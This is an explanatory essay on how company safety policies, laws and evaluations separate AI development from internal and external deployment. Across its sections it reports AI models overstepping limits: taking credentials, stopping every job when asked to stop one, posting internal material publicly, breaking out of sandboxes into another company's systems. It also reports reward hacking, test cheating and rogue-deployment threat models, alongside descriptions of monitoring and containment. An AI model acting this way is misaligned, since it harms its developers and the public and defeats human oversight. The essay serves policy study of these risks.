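# Where AI development ends and deployment begins: how company policies, laws, export controls and proposed treaties draw the line

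## What do "development" and "deployment" mean, and why does the line matter?

In AI policy, development is everything a company does to build a model before putting it to its intended use, including training and testing. Deployment is making the model available for use. It is external if anyone outside the company can use the model and internal if only the company can. Many safety rules for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level) begin to apply only when a company "deploys" a model, and laws, company policies and treaty proposals define that moment differently.

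The exact moment of deployment matters mainly because companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and may never release some. During that time, a rule tied to release does not apply, whatever the model can do.

### From pretraining to release

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In pretraining, engineers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model gets good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. At this point, only the training team can use the model, and it has no access to anything beyond the text it is given.

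Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for its 2023 model, describes the version that uses human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. Developers now also give the model tasks, such as repairing a program, in a practice computer environment where it can run commands, and reward it when the result passes. A model set up to act with tools in this way is called an agent. The model therefore acts before its training ends, though it is supposed to act only on replicas or walled-off machines. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that spring, staff used software to screen a significant fraction of the transcripts from this stage and found some "reward hacking", in which a model collects the reward without doing the task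 as intended.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Each one is a working model. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request. Researchers use these to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Companies also evaluate models during this work. OpenAI built automatic tests to compare checkpoints during training, and in August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe early versions of GPT-4. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations. People outside a company may therefore use a model well before its release, on the company's terms. The model gets the tools each test requires, such as a search engine or a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other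 systems.

When staff start using the model for real work, it can suddenly access and do much more. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list permissions that a company can give an internal system but would never give one it sells: reading private code, writing to experimental code, launching training runs, and calling on other internal AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that steer the model's behaviour.

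After that, a company may give selected outsiders access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. General release gives access to anyone with an account, usually through an interface that meters and logs their use. The model can then interact with any system its customers connect to it.

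Even general release is not always a single event. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement of 9 June, describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced the next version that September, with the same split. Each new version has its own checkpoints, tests and staff use, so at any time a company is probably selling one model and using a newer one internally.

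### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available while keeping "access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Several later writers have adopted or adapted this definition. Under it, a model counts as deployed once it is available, even if nobody has used it for work yet. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but, to distinguish deployment from development, add that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and generating value. A model that staff can open but have so far only tested is therefore deployed under the first definition but not the second.

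The word "exclusively" is also hard to apply. Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos Preview with some external pilot users, so on a strict reading those versions were no longer internal. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites other researchers who allow for a few outside experts, and uses "internal deployment" to cover quite different situations, some temporary and some lasting for a model's whole life. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count even a public model as being in "internal use" when the company runs it internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) instead defines internal use by purpose, as use in the developer's own research, development and operations.

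Stix and colleagues describe internal deployment in terms of the system, who has access to it, and what they use it for. The system may have weaker safeguards than the public version, partly because safeguards often reduce capability and companies have less incentive to accept that reduction for internal use. It may also have permission to read or change code, training data, and even the oversight mechanisms that apply to it or its successor. The whole company, certain teams, or a handful of executives might have access. Other AI systems might too, possibly with no human users at all. Uses range from answering an employee's questions, to taking over part of someone's work, to working independently in place of a team.

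They acknowledged that much of this was guesswork, because in April 2025 they could find no public evidence about what internal systems had permission to access. There is more evidence now, but most of it comes from the companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders without access to the models and the infrastructure around them can hardly check a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

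### How long the gap lasts

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public in March 2023. Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues both say it spent about six months inside OpenAI, though counting from August gives closer to seven. OpenAI says that during this time it evaluated the model, tested it adversarially, and repeatedly improved both the model and its safeguards. One early version, which had minimal safeguards, posed increased risks in areas such as planning attacks. This period counts as internal deployment if the model only has to be available within the company, but much of it looks like ordinary development if the model has to be doing useful work for the company.

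Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. This time, the progress in capabilities worried the company enough that it kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that it might act against Anthropic from inside. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model publicly six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners. It had no plan to release that model generally, so a rule that applied only from general release would never have covered it.

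Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has been getting shorter, and they cite GPT-5, which the evaluation group METR had for three weeks before launch. That is thin evidence for a trend. As they note, the three weeks cover only METR's access, and OpenAI may have had the model for much longer. Length is also a poor measure of exposure, since six weeks of agents working on a company's live systems could plausibly matter more than six months of experts questioning a chatbot.

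### The picture that law took from products

Kwon and Casper trace the regulatory problem to assumptions from ordinary product law. It assumes that development and deployment happen at separate times and that the danger comes from outside users, so it imposes duties when the product enters the market. This is sensible for most goods. A manufacturer designs, builds and tests a kettle before selling it, and until the sale the kettle can scald only the staff. The sale happens on a particular date, and an inspector can find the seller.

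European product law has several terms for the moment a product is sold or first used. Pistillo discusses "placing on the market", "making available" and "putting into service". The EU's official guide to its product rules ties "putting into service" to the end user's first use of a product for its intended purpose. For AI, this raises the question of whether a company can be its own end user, which does not come up with products such as kettles.

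Some dangerous industries have never been regulated this way. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear facilities, where US inspectors sit on site, and to drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. Waiting for the sale is therefore a choice, and it suits products that do little until somebody buys them, which is not true of frontier models.

A model checkpoint can be put to use before training is over. Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing how it trained the model, partly in response to what those versions had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with the earlier versions, and the two-stage picture would place all of them in "development". Some versions took credentials for messaging and source-control services from a computer's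 memory. One, asked to stop a single evaluation job, stopped every similar job anyone was running, and another posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Anthropic believes the models were trying to finish assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals of their own, and that the risk was manageable. It also admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

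A model can also be valuable to its developer without having any customers. By the time Kwon and Casper wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes a company figure of roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Stix and colleagues expected this kind of value to turn companies against release, since a firm whose best model speeds up its own research has good reason to keep that model from competitors. That part of the forecast is not clearly coming true. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because attackers might do damage with it, and it put a model of the same class on general sale about two months after announcing the first. Still, release has become optional, because a company can benefit from using its models internally.

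Unlike ordinary products, AI models help to build their successors. In a small way this is routine, and the training data for Mythos Preview included text that other models had generated. Amodei has also described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Stix and colleagues worry about a loop in which each model does more of the research behind the next one and people understand less of the result. A model, or a malicious employee using one, could also pass a fault to the next model by corrupting the data or code used to train it. It is hard to judge how far this loop has progressed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in its safety policy, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

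Release still changes a great deal, because it multiplies the number of users and the company no longer knows who they are. Kwon and Casper grant that a company can accept weaker safeguards for internal use because it controls the environment and its users are employees. The disagreement is over how good that control is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. These models were working inside the companies, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover that use.

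### The events that start a rule

A trigger is the event that makes a rule start to apply. Existing and proposed rules use five main kinds of trigger, and one law may combine several.

- Release: the duty begins when a company makes a model available to people outside it, by selling access, for example, or by publishing the weights.
- Internal use: the duty begins when a company puts a model to work for itself, as in the California and New York laws that Delaney and colleagues describe, which call for a review of safeguards before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively internally".
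- Capability: the duty begins when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, which several companies' safety policies call a capability threshold.
- Transfer: the duty begins when a controlled item, such as an advanced chip or a set of model weights, crosses a border or passes to a foreign recipient.
- Compute: the duty begins when a company plans, starts or completes a training run that takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

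## When do AI companies' own safety policies require safeguards?

The largest AI developers publish safety policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Under most of these policies, capability tests determine which safeguards a model needs, and the company's plans for the model determine when it needs them. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need tighter security for its weights immediately, but might not need filters on its answers until customers can use it.

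Each AI company writes its own safety policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change it. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds.

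A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, the model can give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that are useful in an attack. In self-improvement, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

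A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger. For example, the model might help an expert design a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, or break into many hardened systems without human help. For self-improvement, one test is whether AI causes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

OpenAI's policy allows it to keep training a model with High capability if its security controls are good enough, but it cannot deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would count as adequate protection at that level.

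OpenAI's framework does not formally define "deployment" but uses the word broadly. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". OpenAI can also assess a checkpoint during training if it expects severe risks to arise before release.

The detailed requirements for High are narrower than the general rule, and they differ by category:

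- Biological and chemical: OpenAI must secure the model, and must guard against misuse before external deployment.
- Cybersecurity: OpenAI must do the same, and must also guard against misalignment (the model acting in ways its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment".
- Self-improvement: OpenAI must secure the model.

Self-improvement has the lightest list of safeguards, which is odd because a model that speeds up AI research does that work mostly inside the company. Going by the list alone, OpenAI could give such a model to its whole research staff without any safeguards against misalignment, unless the model was also High in cybersecurity. The general rule may prevent this, because it requires safeguards before any High system is "deployed" and OpenAI counts some internal agents as deployments. OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible extra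 step for High models that can carry out long tasks without direction. It does not say how many users or agents make an internal deployment "large-scale".

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the model has crossed it, a Safeguards Report follows, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work, and the remaining risk. This report is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For misalignment, the argument might be that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do harm. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject,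 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

How much the framework binds OpenAI is debatable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework for addressing misalignment during internal deployment but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

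### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had no Critical models and expected to update the text before it had one. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when its statement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

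OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", a weaker finding than "has reached". It introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and better protection for the weights. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

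It was still less than the halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements and could continue, though a significant number of jobs remained paused. (OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks for a separate reason, after its test agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.) OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, but the framework also calls for extra safeguards on any model that the company forecasts will reach that level.

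OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this second test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Another attack gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

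In the same post, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had considered two dangers, malicious users and the model itself taking unauthorised actions, and noted that the second applies during internal development as well as after release. In one simulated test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs when it should have been solving a set task, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of unauthorised action in a simulated environment.

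The framework allows further development only if OpenAI specifies a Critical standard that someone could apply to the next model. OpenAI has described in some detail how it protected Astra, but that description is not quite such a standard.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published, so the text in force still describes Critical models as a future possibility.

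### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, instead groups safeguards by stage, under research, internal deployment and external deployment. It describes the company's practice and does not replace the framework.

During research, the main safeguard is containment. OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The ban on internet access was then only weeks old. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that the ban was a response to a series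 of incidents.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A capable agent can do a lot in an hour, which is presumably one reason for the automatic stop.

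For internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. According to the company's August account, small detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. Since 7 August the company has required this monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, which would include everyday work by staff. Before that summer, it had concentrated on monitoring internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run that used tools.

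For external deployment, safeguards are meant to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale". For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers look for misuse, and riskier accounts face stricter limits. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. It also planned to monitor customers' use for misalignment, with monitors like those it runs internally. When a monitor stops a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but the task ends for developers using the API.

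One advantage of the stages over the High and Critical levels is that containment does not have to wait for a test to show that the model is dangerous, because every frontier model goes through research.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and EU legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, and the newer one's top level for cyberattacks is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. However, the newer document defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

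OpenAI's governance framework assesses the risks of models available outside the company. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. So it would cover an internal agent that might evade its monitors, but not necessarily an internal model whose only danger was misuse by an employee. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. OpenAI separately protects unreleased weights with measures that include encryption, logging and approval by more than one person.

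### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy used to work more like OpenAI's. The first version, in 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By October 2024, the policy had two standards for more dangerous models, one for security and one for deployment. Anthropic (2026) describes them as separate requirements, so a model could need better protection against theft without needing stricter limits on its use.

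In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the promise to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The version that took effect on 8 July still contains a few conditional promises. Anthropic would delay development if it had a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards and its own were worse. It remains free to pause in other cases.

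Anthropic also uses "deployed" for both internal and public use, without formally defining it. Deploying a model now mainly obliges the company to publish. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones. The report covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined that it poses risks of serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic identifies an internal model whose risks go well beyond its published analyses, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

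The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, which may come some time after staff start using the model. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before Anthropic announced it, so even a prompt determination could have left most of that period without a published analysis. The report does not have to come before internal use. Anthropic must later discuss whether its decisions to deploy the riskier models internally between reports still seem reasonable. The policy also does not require a hold like the 24-hour one Anthropic imposed on Mythos Preview.

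Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

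The policy includes something closer to a safety case, mostly as an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Under this recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have some capacity to act alone and deceive. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. A model can meet these criteria because staff give it more access, even if its weights stay the same.

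For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, including filters on the model's answers and security for its weights. Anthropic has otherwise replaced its separate security and deployment standards with a single argument that has to cover both misuse through products and theft of the weights.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls for a certain level of security for the model's weights and, separately, a safety case before external launch. The 2025 revision extended safety cases to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the critical capability levels for AI research. This goes further than Anthropic's risk reports because the review is supposed to happen before deployment.

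Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 controls internal use by limiting who has access. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes that Meta has identified, Meta does not release it, and only a core research team may use it. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. These rules would prevent Meta from using a high-risk model across the company, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies can allow such use.

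xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies more on numerical pass marks for deployment, such as a dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK. It is easy to check whether a model has met a mark like this, though one that lied 49% of the time would pass.

All three of these texts date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Company | During training | Before internal use | Before release | Separate trigger for securing weights? |
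|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls at High; full safeguards at Critical, or a halt | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use, if High in cybersecurity | Safeguards Report if High or Critical | Yes, from High |
| Anthropic | No fixed requirement to pause; delays in a few cases that depend on competitors | No approval step; analysis within 30 days of finding much greater risk | Protections against biological and chemical misuse; published analysis of much more capable models | Not since February 2026 |
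| Google DeepMind (2025) | Weight security that rises with capability | Safety case for large-scale use, at the AI research levels | Safety case at a critical capability level | Yes |
| Meta (2025) | Stop at critical risk | Core research team only, at high risk | No release until risk falls to moderate | No, the same risk levels govern security and access |

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all single out "large-scale" internal use and let each company decide what counts as large. The roughly 30,000 agents reported at Anthropic in August 2026 would surely qualify, but a few dozen agents with permission to change training code might not, even though they could do more damage.

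### Why the rules are lighter inside

One of several reasons companies have given for requiring less strict safeguards for internal models is that they know the users. In October 2024, Anthropic required systems for general access to withstand intensive adversarial testing, but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users. In a May 2025 policy change, it argued that the main biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people having unguarded access, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk.

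Companies also control the environment around an unreleased model, so they can log what staff do, restrict who can access the model, and run it on machines with limited connections. They also need to test what a model can do without its refusals, so OpenAI measures capabilities on versions that rarely refuse.

These are good reasons for relaxing some safeguards, but they mostly concern misuse. Knowing who the users are does little to prevent a model from doing something nobody asked for. Anthropic recognised this in the same May 2025 change, noting that the threats from automated AI research generally involve AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". It now goes further on human insiders too, recommending that once AI can automate research, developers be able to show that even the employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from it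 in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers take account of internal tools that are less restricted than their products.

Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that internal models might combine wider access with weaker safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, internal models were running "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and got around the controls that should have isolated them. After later tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

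The need to test explains why OpenAI had turned off refusals. It is a weaker reason for not having a monitor that can stop an agent that leaves its sandbox, because such a monitor need not interfere with the test. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

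## When are models tested, and what happens before the test?

Under most company safety policies, a model gets stronger safeguards only after a test shows that it needs them, so the timing of the test matters. AI companies often call these tests "pre-deployment evaluations", where "deployment" nearly always means public release. The company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

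### Who tests a model, and which version they get

The developer tests a model first and most often. Its staff can test any checkpoint, and they report to the people who decide on safeguards and release.

Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, usually start testing later and have less access. They mostly work through an API, which lets them send the model prompts without holding its weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that this does not let them see the live systems in which the company uses the model. Until recently they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). METR followed a similar schedule, telling the US government in its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that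 it tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, "typically before they were released to the public".

Some evaluators get more than API access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR could read the model's written reasoning and used AI to search it for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests. METR concluded that this was unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

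Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack, and has tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

These outsiders give the developer evidence, usually about whether a model is safe to release and with what safeguards, but none of them decides whether the company goes ahead. The companies have also left themselves room to skip outside evaluations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise them "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

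### Whether the tests come before staff use

In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked five developers whether outside evaluators had finished their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment". The published table shows only three answers, one "after", one "before" and one "partial". "Partial" meant that before broad internal use, outsiders had finished testing the model for hacking ability, scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (knowing, for example, that it is being tested).

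The institute also asked how much safety testing each company required before broad internal use. OpenAI cited its rule on models at the Critical level. One company had no formal requirements for internal use, and another said it required the same effort as for external release.

A third question was about safeguards on internal use. Two companies said they restricted staff access to helpful-only models to limited periods and legitimate research needs. One of them also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. No company chose the options for analysing every internal interaction or monitoring outputs live, although two of the companies replied in general terms instead of choosing from the list.

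These are the companies' own accounts, and they predate the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026. The survey options also set no minimum number of staff for a "broad" deployment. A company could truthfully answer "before" if a few hundred engineers had already been using the model, or if it had tested early once without any rule requiring it to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and they tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. This weakens the case for relying on early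 testing alone, because a company that finds a dangerous capability early may still have no safeguard ready and no firm duty to stop. The scores measure what the policies promise, and actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

The clearest documented test before internal use is the one Anthropic ran during its 24-hour hold on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic seems to have made such checks a regular practice, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process". The Mythos Preview check was short, though, and Anthropic ran it itself. The model passed, but its early versions later caused a series of incidents inside the company. A day of testing could perhaps rule out the worst behaviour, but it did not show Anthropic how the model would behave over weeks of real work.

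### METR's argument for testing earlier

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing AI models just before release rests on a bad analogy with other consumer products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. Testing AI this way would work if most of the risk came from malicious customers or very wide use.

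A powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could secretly use the model for their own ends. The model could also pursue goals nobody gave it, possibly while still in training, by sabotaging research, copying its weights out of the company or persuading people to help it. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this.

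METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risks from a model's use by taking it off the market or stopping staff from using it, but if it only stops training, the weights it already has can still be stolen. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what their next model will be able to do and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

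METR thinks, partly on grounds of consent, that the public should know what companies are doing about any risks they impose on it, even for unreleased models. People also need time to prepare. For example, someone who knows that AI can produce photorealistic images of any scene has reason to distrust a shocking photograph.

Testing helps more with some of these dangers than with others. It can help a company determine how much security a model needs, but it does not prevent theft by itself. METR therefore also asks for better security and monitoring, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A test before internal use would also miss anything the model did during training. METR accepts that tests before release are still necessary, and that keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft.

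When METR wrote this, the danger from misaligned agents was largely hypothetical, but the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 made it concrete. Apollo Research points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo is clearly right about the timing, though it has an interest in the argument because it has been preparing to work inside AI companies as an evaluator.

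### Reviewing the company as well as the model

Assessing a company at regular intervals, whatever it is launching, avoids tying tests to release dates. METR tried this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that the agents could not have made them very hard to shut down.

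The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves or leave, without any announcement, at any point before approving its use. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

Anthropic's risk reports cover internal use as well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The August 2026 report covers the situation on 15 July, when Anthropic's most capable model, "Model 2", was unreleased. Anthropic argues there that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. If so, a test timed for release comes after the riskier use has begun.

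Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

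The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it asked for no redactions. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but had little ability to check the facts behind it.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

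### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* went further, recommending that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess similar risks. If the evaluators asked for more information, the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing.

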